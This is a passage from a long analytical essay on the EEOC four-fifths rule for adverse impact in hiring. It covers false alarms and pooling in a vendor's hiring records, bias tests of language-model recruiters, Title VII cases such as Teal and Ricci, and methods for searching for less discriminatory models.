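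In *Watson*, O'Connor cited Shoben as well as Boardman and Vining's *The Role of Probative Statistics in Employment Discrimination Cases* (1983). Raghavan and Kim list both among the early critics who thought the ratio "highly problematic if deployed as a rule for identifying discrimination", which is a narrower criticism than calling the ratio useless.

Shoben's remedy, a test of statistical significance, would solve the problem with the shop but not the one with the chain, because even a very small difference can be statistically significant when there are enough applicants.

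### False alarms and missed disparities

Two early papers in *Management Science* examined the rule's errors more formally. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* analyzed the agencies' guidelines quantitatively. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* provided a model, for employers that fill a fixed number of jobs, to calculate exactly how often the rule indicates adverse impact where none exists and how often it misses real adverse impact.

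Follett and Welch (1983), in *Testing for Discrimination in Employment Practices*, explain the reasoning with slips of paper. Suppose an employer has 100 employees, 20 of them Black, and promotes 50 of the 100. Someone writes "promoted" on 50 slips and "not promoted" on another 50, mixes them in a hat and draws 20 for the Black employees. Repeating this many times shows how large a disparity chance alone tends to produce.

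The next table applies the same reasoning to four employers that choose people at random, so every alarm is false. It counts an alarm whichever group has the lower selection rate.

| Applicants and jobs | Ratio below 0.80 | Gap above 1.96 standard deviations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 white and 10 Black applicants for 13 jobs | 44% | 6% | 6% |
| 200 white and 100 Black applicants for 135 jobs | 11% | 7% | 7% |
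| 1,000 men and 1,000 women for 40 jobs | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| 10,000 men and 10,000 women for 9,800 jobs | Almost never | 5% | Almost never |

The employer with 40 jobs most resembles one that uses hiring software. Because it selects so few of its 2,000 applicants, the reliability of the ratio depends mainly on the 40 hires. If it hires 23 men and 17 women, the ratio is 0.74. A random draw would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in five.

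A court could instead require a disparity to be statistically significant at the 5% level and also violate the four-fifths rule. This combination works well against false alarms, because it would not flag a small shop for a gap that could easily be due to chance, or a large chain for a small gap that is significant only because the chain has so many applicants.

But requiring both a ratio below 0.80 and a gap above 1.96 standard deviations also misses more real disparities. Suppose the shop's methods give each white applicant a 50% chance of a job and each Black applicant a 30% chance. With 20 white and 10 Black applicants, the ratio would fall below 0.80 about 71% of the time, but the gap would exceed 1.96 standard deviations only about 17% of the time. A court that required both would miss the disparity about five times in six. The rule would also help large employers. The Black candidates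 in the opening table failed five times as often as the white candidates, but they would lose because their ratio was 0.92, above the 0.80 cutoff.

Follett and Welch point out that testing many practices at once creates a further difficulty. If an employer has 14 independent, neutral practices and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, there is about an even chance that at least one will fail. Conversely, many small disparities that all disadvantage the same group may be very unlikely as a set, even if none is statistically significant alone. To interpret the result for a disputed practice, an analyst therefore needs to know how many practices were tested.

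### One vendor's records, pooled and separated

This difficulty arises on a much larger scale when one vendor screens applicants for hundreds of jobs. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, the company that described a ratio above 0.80 as a legal requirement in its toolkit. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

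Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, pymetrics did not recommend about 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

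About 40% of applicants reported their race. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, no racial group had an impact ratio below 0.80. They then examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and counted it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was at least 1.96 standard deviations.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Pooled ratio | Positions examined | Positions showing adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
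|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got similar results when they pooled the data, so the arithmetic was sound. But pooling can hide large disparities. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of two jobs. The model for one job recommends 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants, and the model for the other does the reverse. The ratio of selection rates is 0.67 for each job, with a gap of 2.8 standard deviations, but the pooled ratio is 1.00.

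Pooling can also create a disparity that no job has. Suppose one job accepts 80% of every group and another accepts 20% of every group. Of 100 white applicants, 80 apply for the first job and 20 for the second. Of 100 Black applicants, 20 apply for the first and 80 for the second. The pooled rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47, even though neither employer treated the groups differently. Pooled figures can therefore hide a disparity or create one, which makes them unreliable for both plaintiffs and defendants.

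Bommasani and colleagues argue that position-by-position analysis fits the law better, and the Uniform Guidelines do measure adverse impact separately for each job. New York City's audit rule is weaker on this point because the city's worked example appears to pool all positions into one calculation. A vendor with results like these could publish a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants while 82 of its clients' positions showed adverse impact.

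### Correcting for hundreds of tests

With 772 positions to test, chance alone would produce about 39 gaps of two standard deviations in either direction. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The analyst first calculates, for each position, how often chance would produce a gap at least as large, then lists the positions from the smallest probability to the largest. The threshold is 0.05 ÷ 772 for the first position, twice that for the second, and so on down the list. The analyst finds the last position that meets its own threshold and keeps it and every position above it. The correction is meant to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the positions kept are false alarms, or about four of the 82 that remained.

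The correction removes most of the positions adverse to Hispanic applicants but leaves more than half of those adverse to Black applicants, which is good evidence that the results for Black applicants are not mainly noise. The correction doesn't address another source of error, which is that the analysis compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and in small samples the best group is often the luckiest. Even white applicants, who had the highest pooled rate, average a ratio of 0.96 across positions. Black applicants average 0.84, compared with 0.90 when the data are pooled, and luck may explain part of that difference.

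Luck probably doesn't explain most of the 82 positions, though. The records included about as many Black applicants as Hispanic applicants, so the comparison with the luckiest group should have affected both similarly. Yet only six positions were adverse to Hispanic applicants after the correction.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all applications Black applicants made. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each position, 11,513 more of these applications would have succeeded at this stage.

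None of this shows that pymetrics or its clients broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent evidence of whether the games predicted good work, and they did not know whether a less discriminatory alternative existed or whom the employers finally hired. Because most applicants did not report their race, the true number of affected positions might be higher, as the researchers expect. The records come from one vendor with an unusual method, and software that scores résumés might give different results.

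A vendor could have an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group at every position and still repeatedly reject the same people. In the same data, 4% of those who applied for ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Most applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so one weak performance could count against someone at several employers. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

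### One low ratio among 34

Researchers also use the impact ratio to test language models that act as recruiters. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented profiles for decisions about hiring, lending and medical care. They changed only the name on each profile, to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They also varied the instructions, for example by asking a model to decide directly or to reason first. This produced 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions.

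Only one combination had a ratio below 0.80. When Anthropic's Sonnet model made direct hiring decisions, it advanced 50.0% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. The disparity favored Black women, whereas researchers who run such experiments usually look for discrimination against Black applicants.

Morla and colleagues describe the ratio as a screening statistic and warn against treating it as a finding about software in use. They chose the 24 hiring profiles deliberately, so the profiles do not represent any real group of applicants. They also warn that the four-fifths rule easily flags disparities in samples this small because it does not account for sampling error. The model evaluated each profile twice under each type of name, so the percentages correspond to 24 and 31 advances out of 48. If those decisions were independent,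 the gap would be only 1.4 standard deviations.

The same profiles appeared under every type of name, so the groups being compared were not independent. This makes the experiment more sensitive than a comparison of two separate groups of applicants, since the strength of the profiles cannot explain the difference. Morla and colleagues therefore shuffled the name labels within each profile to see how large a difference in the model's scores would arise if the names had no effect. In four of the 34 combinations, all involving hiring, the actual difference was larger than chance would be likely to produce, even after a correction for multiple tests. One of the four was the combination with the ratio of 0.774. The other three had ratios of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97, so an analyst relying on the four-fifths rule would have missed them.

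White men's names received the lowest scores in all four, but only by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Morla and colleagues say the direction of this gap is the result they would most expect a new experiment to overturn. Names also suggest social class and vary in familiarity, so the models may have responded to something besides race and sex.

In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and mistakenly took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They later proved that, if scores are normally distributed, this calculation gives about 2.25 even when the groups are truly equal, because the highest and lowest of six scores are likely to be further apart than two scores chosen at random. Auditors who compare several groups, such as a dozen combinations of race and sex,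 face a similar problem.

Some researchers respond to the weaknesses of one measure by using many. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a candidate-ranking method with nine measures in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). Changing applicants' personal details had a tolerable effect on their scores and on who stayed on the shortlist, but measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how good the ranking was gave borderline results. The researchers conclude that nobody should reduce an audit to a single score. However, one of the borderline results was for the neutral version, which had no added demographic details, so it could not be a sign of bias against a group. More measures reveal more kinds of problem but also produce more false alarms.

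### Which uses of a threshold survive

These faults matter most when courts use a threshold to decide lawsuits. If courts treated every ratio below 0.80 as a prima facie case, the shop would have to justify results that a random draw could easily have produced. If they required such a ratio, the candidates who failed a test five times as often would have no claim. A threshold of two standard deviations is sound for deciding whether chance is a plausible explanation, but not whether the disparity is large enough to matter or whether an expert should have pooled the data.

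An agency that uses a threshold to choose whom to investigate can tolerate more mistakes. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) grants that the rule has "intuitive appeal," and an official can apply it with a calculator. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that even their uncorrected list might be useful to the EEOC, since it can choose which employers to investigate. That list flags 136 of the 772 positions examined for Black applicants, while the pooled ratio flags none. The threshold is still useful for choosing investigations if the agency applies it to each job and combines several years of results where the numbers are small.

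Requiring employers to publish figures is still defensible, as long as they publish the number of people in each group along with the ratio. Readers can then calculate the standard deviations, the range around the ratio and the difference in failure rates. New York City already requires the number of applicants in each category, but once an auditor has pooled several jobs, readers cannot recover the figures for each one. A law that required disclosure only when the pooled ratio fell below 0.80 would not have required any disclosure about pymetrics.

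A developer who tests a model before release can get a useful warning from the ratio but not much reassurance, because the test data may include too few successful candidates and later applicants may differ from the people in the data. The company pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built, yet 82 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants once real people applied.

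## Whether a selection system may be built to meet a threshold

A developer whose model has an impact ratio of 0.70 can leave the employer to justify the disparity, or can change the model until the ratio reaches 0.80. The three main ways to change it are to give each group its own cut-off, to penalize disparity during training, and to train several models and keep one that is about as accurate as the rest but has a smaller disparity. An auditor could not tell from the final ratio alone which method the developer had used, but a court would want to know because the methods treat applicants differently.

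### Three ways to reach 0.80

The employer in the earlier example hired 100 of 200 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants. The white selection rate is 50%, so a ratio of 0.80 requires a Black selection rate of 40%, or five more Black hires. Suppose the employer hired everyone who scored at least 70, and five Black and ten white applicants scored between 67 and 69. If the employer lowers the cut-off to 67 for Black applicants only, it hires those five and reaches 0.80, but still rejects the ten white applicants who scored in the same range.

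If the employer lowered the cut-off to 67 for everybody, it would hire 110 white applicants and 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.73, which is still below 0.80. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the employer would have to hire about 200 people instead of 135 to reach 0.80 with a common cut-off.

A training penalty works at an earlier stage. A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. One common measure is cross-entropy. If the model gave a 90% chance to something that then happened, the loss for that case is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gave only a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.30. The developer adds a term for disparity:

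total loss = average prediction loss + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one model has a prediction loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.15, and another has a loss of 0.52 and a gap of 0.05. When λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.515 and 0.525, so training favors the more accurate model. When λ is 0.3, the totals are 0.545 and 0.535, so training favors the model with the smaller gap. A constraint is stricter because it rules out every model with a ratio below 0.80 on the training data, however accurate. Neither the penalty nor the constraint guarantees that ratio among actual applicants.

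Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, which makes it possible to choose among finished models. A developer might train 50 models with different inputs or random starting points, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the one with the smallest disparity. The ratio may still be well below 0.80 if none of the accurate models does better.

### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

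Since 1991, section 2000e-2(l) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The provision has no exception for an employer trying to correct a disparity. An employer would violate it by adding three points to every Black applicant's score or by lowering the cut-off by three points for Black applicants.

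The employer would probably be liable even if a court accepted a vendor's argument that a résumé score is not a "test", a word the section does not define. Hiring the five Black applicants and rejecting the ten white ones because of race looks like ordinary disparate treatment, and under section 2000e-2(m) a plaintiff need only show that race was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice. Business necessity is no defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

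If a model receives each applicant's race as an input, a training penalty can cause it to add a few points to one group's scores, which has the same effect as setting separate cut-offs for two groups, even if no one chose to set them. A developer who uses a penalty therefore needs to keep race out of the finished model's inputs, even though training requires the race of past applicants.

### Why a balanced final result is no defense

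Connecticut tried to correct a disparity after a test instead of changing the test. Four Black employees of its Department of Income Maintenance were provisional supervisors and had to pass a written exam to keep those posts. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), an impact ratio of 0.68. The four employees were among those who failed, and they sued.

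About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative action program. According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The process as a whole now favored Black candidates, with an impact ratio of 0.59 for white candidates.

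The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense. According to *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990), most federal courts that had considered such a defense had accepted it. The Supreme Court rejected it five to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects the individual employee, so promoting other Black people was no defense against the claims of those who had failed an unjustified test. The state still had to show that the exam measured skills that supervisors needed.

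Justice Lewis Powell's dissent, which O'Connor joined six years before she wrote *Watson*, accused the majority of inconsistency. He wrote that the plaintiffs had proved their case with figures for Black candidates as a group, then objected when the state used figures for the same group. He predicted that governments with little money would abandon testing and adopt "simple quota hiring". His point about group figures has some force, but the majority's rule still makes sense if the exam rejected capable people for no good reason, because promoting other candidates does not help the people it rejected.

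*Teal* limits what a developer can achieve by controlling the final ratio. Suppose software rejects everyone without a degree and then ranks the remaining applicants in a way that brings the overall ratio to 0.80. A Black applicant without a degree could still challenge the degree requirement, and a developer who checked only the final list would miss the problem. It is less clear how *Teal* applies to a model that combines education with 20 other inputs, because Brennan described the Connecticut exam as a "pass-fail barrier" and no single input to the model is decisive.

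### What New Haven could not do

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The table below gives the results reported in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) and adds impact ratios and standard deviations, calculated in the usual way.

| Exam | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio | Gap from white candidates, in standard deviations |
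|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 25 of 43 | 58.1% | 1.00 | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 6 of 19 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Captain | White | 16 of 25 | 64.0% | 1.00 | |
| Captain | Black | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |

The city could promote only from the top scorers, so it could not have considered any Black candidate for the posts then vacant. After a bitter public debate and threats of lawsuits from both sides, it threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exam sued for disparate treatment and won five to four.

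Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had acted because of race, whatever its motive. An employer may act because of race to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. He rejected the firefighters' argument that the employer must actually be violating the law, because employers would then hardly dare to correct anything. He also rejected the city's argument that an honest fear of liability was enough, because he thought that standard would create a "de facto quota system". He cited the plurality opinion in *Watson* for that concern.

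Every ratio for Black and Hispanic candidates was far below 0.80, and nobody disputed that the city faced a prima facie case. Kennedy called a prima facie case "far from a strong basis in evidence", because the city would be liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. Similarly, a company whose model falls below the four-fifths threshold has a reason to examine the model, but the low ratio does not by itself permit the company to discard the results because of race.

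New Haven also pointed to changes it might have made to the scoring. The written exam counted for 60% of the total and the oral exam for 40%. With weights of 30% and 70%, the city could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain. Kennedy found no evidence that the new weights would have been equally valid, and added that changing them could well have violated the ban on altering scores. He said that rounding scores into bands after seeing the results, in order to make minority scores look higher, would have violated the ban.

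An impact ratio does not help detect what New Haven did wrong. In an example that Briscoe and Gebremedhin based on the case, promoting people on the test results gives a ratio of 0.38. Discarding the test leaves every group with a selection rate of zero, which they treat as a ratio of 1.00. A program that optimized only for equal selection rates would therefore make the decision that the Supreme Court found unlawful.

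Kennedy was more permissive about what an employer does before it gives a test. He wrote that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from considering how to design one "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". The consultants who wrote New Haven's exams included extra minority firefighters when they studied the jobs, so that the exams would not unintentionally favor white candidates. Two of the three assessors on each oral panel were minorities. Kennedy described these steps with approval, though he did not have to decide whether they were lawful.

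### When race-conscious design becomes disparate treatment

Kennedy's distinction between designing a test and discarding its results gives developers their best argument, but giving applicants a fair opportunity does not necessarily mean achieving a ratio of 0.80. Although Scalia joined the majority opinion in full, he wrote in his concurrence that an employer would "surely" be guilty of discrimination if it avoided a quota but intentionally designed its hiring practices to achieve the same result, because the discrimination would be occurring "just one step up the chain".

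The dispute became sharper after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", but his opinion still allowed universities to consider how race had affected an applicant's life.

Some legal scholars have defended race-aware models as affirmative action. That defense accepts that using race in design needs a special justification, which has been much harder to supply since the Harvard decision. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that before requiring a justification, a court should ask whether the particular design choice discriminates against anybody. In her view, many do not. For example, a developer who finds that a model predicts badly for Black applicants because the data contain few of them could collect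 more data. The developer would be paying attention to race, but would not be taking anything from a white applicant because of race.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) applies similar reasoning to choosing among models. In the Harvard case, the Court objected to race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, but a developer comparing models looks at totals for each group and does not make decisions about individuals based on race. The paper also distinguishes the Constitution from the civil rights statutes, which already require employers to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts.

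Section 2000e-2(m) gives Scalia's objection some support, because it covers race as a motivating factor in "any employment practice", and choosing a model could count as one. But section 2000e-2 also makes an employer liable for refusing an alternative practice with less disparate impact, and an employer could hardly comply if considering the racial effects of two practices were always disparate treatment. Kennedy said in *Ricci* that courts should give effect to both prohibitions where possible. Under the current statute, an employer choosing between two equally good models before anyone applies therefore seems free to pick the one with less disparate impact. However, the June 2026 Justice Department opinion treats even a race-neutral change as discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

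Public employers face an extra difficulty because the Constitution binds them directly. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* points out that doctrine gives conflicting answers about using neutral means to achieve racial diversity. Under some decisions on racial classifications, an institution may not use race if neutral means would achieve diversity, which implies that it may use the neutral means. Under other decisions, a neutral policy is unconstitutional if the government adopted it because of its harmful effect on a racial group.

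Training penalties are harder to assess than a choice among models, because the result depends on what the model learns from the penalty. The model might put less weight on unbroken work history, a criterion that excludes some good workers. It might instead give extra points for membership in a Black professional society, even though membership does not predict performance. Applicants with identical résumés would get the same score in either case, but the extra points would make membership a proxy for race. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, writes that no clear legal test yet exists for such proxies.

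Timing also matters. A vendor that replaces its model before the next group applies is like a city designing next year's exam. If it rescores people who have already applied because it dislikes the racial distribution, its position is much closer to New Haven's. The analogy is imperfect because Kennedy relied partly on the firefighters' expectations, and applicants for most jobs have not studied for months to meet published criteria.

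### Searching for a better model instead of a fixed number

The law could keep employers from designing to a number by extending the existing rule about less discriminatory alternatives to require the smallest disparity possible without making selection worse. A company with a ratio of 0.60 might meet this standard because no better model exists, while a company with a ratio of 0.85 might fail because it ignored an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.95.

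The idea is easier to see by comparing four models:

| Model | Prediction loss | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Model B predicts as well as A and has a smaller gap. Once an employer uses B, it can reduce the gap further only by accepting worse predictions. Models B, C and D form a trade-off curve, which researchers call a Pareto frontier. A model on the curve may still have a large gap, and the curve does not show how much accuracy an employer should give up to reduce it.

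Fagan proposes comparing models by how much they rely on proxies. Suppose a bank predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. If an analyst adds marital status and the two original variables no longer predict defaults, they worked only by revealing who was divorced. If another model is equally accurate without them, the bank should use that one. Where accuracy differs slightly, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on the total power of proxies, which would be thresholds for a model's inputs rather than its results.

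A company that keeps training models might always find one with slightly less disparity. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a company continues only while the expected reduction in disparity is large enough to justify more training. For example, a company might stop once another round of training would probably reduce the disparity by less than 0.001. It could then show a court that it had searched adequately without proving that it had found the best possible model. But somebody has to decide that 0.001 is too little to pursue, so this approach still needs a numerical threshold, though it applies to the company's effort rather than to the disparity itself.

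Scholars also disagree about who should search for less discriminatory alternatives. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that businesses should make reasonable efforts to do so, and warns that the best alternative may not be an algorithm. A company that compared only résumé models, even 500 of them, would miss a short work trial that did better than any of them. Fagan doubts that defendants can be trusted to conduct a costly search against their own interests, and would leave the search to plaintiffs as long as they can get data for testing.

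### Estimating the curve with limited data

Plaintiffs rarely have such data or the money to train a large model. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way for them to show that a better model exists without building it. The plaintiff would need some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and the amount of data used to train it. With these, the plaintiff would:

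1. Train small models with different values of λ, the penalty on disparity.
2. Plot each model's loss and gap, and draw a curve along the lowest points.
3. Repeat this with other model sizes or amounts of data, if there is money to do so.
4. Fit a formula to the curves and use it to predict the curve for a model as large as the employer's.

In simplified form, the formula is:

lowest loss at a given gap = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(gap)

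*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of training examples. The function *h*, which has three more constants, determines the curve's shape. According to the formula, a larger model or more data moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. If C₃ is 0.5, a common assumption, making the model 100 times larger reduces the size term to a tenth of its value. Because the formula has seven constants, Cen and colleagues say that a plaintiff could fit it with as few as seven small models, though more would be better.

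The plaintiff then compares the employer's model with the predicted curve. If a model of the same size on the curve has the same loss but a gap that is, say, 0.06 smaller, a less discriminatory model should be possible. A large distance from the curve also suggests that the employer could have found an alternative with much less effort than it spent on its own model.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 invented records, each with 20 features and membership in one of two groups. They tried 100 values of λ, with three training runs for each, and found that one set of constants predicted the curves for models of different sizes well, though not perfectly. They kept the amount of data fixed, so the experiment did not test how the curve changes with *D*. The derivation assumes that group membership is unrelated to the other features, but the formula still fitted when they deliberately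 broke this assumption.

These results are encouraging for a first test, but invented records are much simpler than résumés or video interviews. Different sets of constants also fitted the same points, which matters because the plaintiff has to extend the curve far beyond the small models. Cen and colleagues call their method conservative because training a few models rarely finds the best possible ones. But they also suggest that a plaintiff might choose a fitted curve that lies entirely below the observed points. Such a curve could lie below the true one and make the employer's model look worse than it is.

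Even a reliable curve might not be enough in court. The statute requires that the employer have refused to adopt an alternative practice, and a point on a graph is not a practice an employer can adopt. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how courts would treat this evidence, and suggest that it could at least support a request for more access to the model. The plaintiffs in *Mobley*, who could not get the applicant data from Workday, would have trouble producing the curve in the first place.

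### Separating job-related differences from proxies

A trade-off curve treats every part of the gap alike, whether it comes from experience the job requires or from the applicant's name. Causal methods try to separate these sources. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the effect of sex or race on a résumé score into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through job-related qualifications + effect through proxies

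They count education and years of experience as job-related, and name and address as proxies. Suppose men score four points higher than women on average, after the analyst allows for other differences. If 3.5 of those points come from experience and 0.5 from names, the employer would have a better defense than if the proportions were reversed. The impact ratio would be the same in both cases.

To estimate these effects, Yu and colleagues generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US statistics on employment, education, experience and names. They asked language models to score the résumés from 0 to 100, some as text and some as images, with or without a synthetic photograph. Combining occupations, formats, models and two protected traits gave 120 cases. In 53 of them, both qualifications and proxies had a detectable effect. In six, a direct effect and an indirect effect canceled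 out, so an ordinary audit would find almost no total difference.

The result for direct effects is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not show the applicant's sex or race, and suggest that the models inferred these traits from names or education. But by their definitions, an effect that passes through a name or education should count as indirect. One possible explanation is that they grouped variables with many categories before estimating the effects. If they combined many first names into one category, the influence of a particular name could appear as a direct effect. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o mini, are also much less capable than those now available.

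Causal estimates always depend on assumptions about what affects what. An unmeasured cause of both experience and the résumé score could distort the results. Yu and colleagues also assumed, when generating the résumés, that first names depend only on sex and age, and surnames only on race. They have not yet tested the method by planting a known bias in a model and checking whether they recover it.

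Deciding which qualifications are job-related requires legal and moral judgment, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Their default categories would treat education as job-related even in *Griggs*, where Duke Power could not justify its diploma requirement. An applicant's address might be irrelevant to a remote job but relevant to one that requires arriving within 20 minutes of an emergency call. A developer could penalize only the effect of proxies during training and leave job-related differences alone, which would create less pressure to equalize selection rates. But the employer would first have to justify treating each qualification as job-related, and would still have to decide how large a proxy effect to tolerate.
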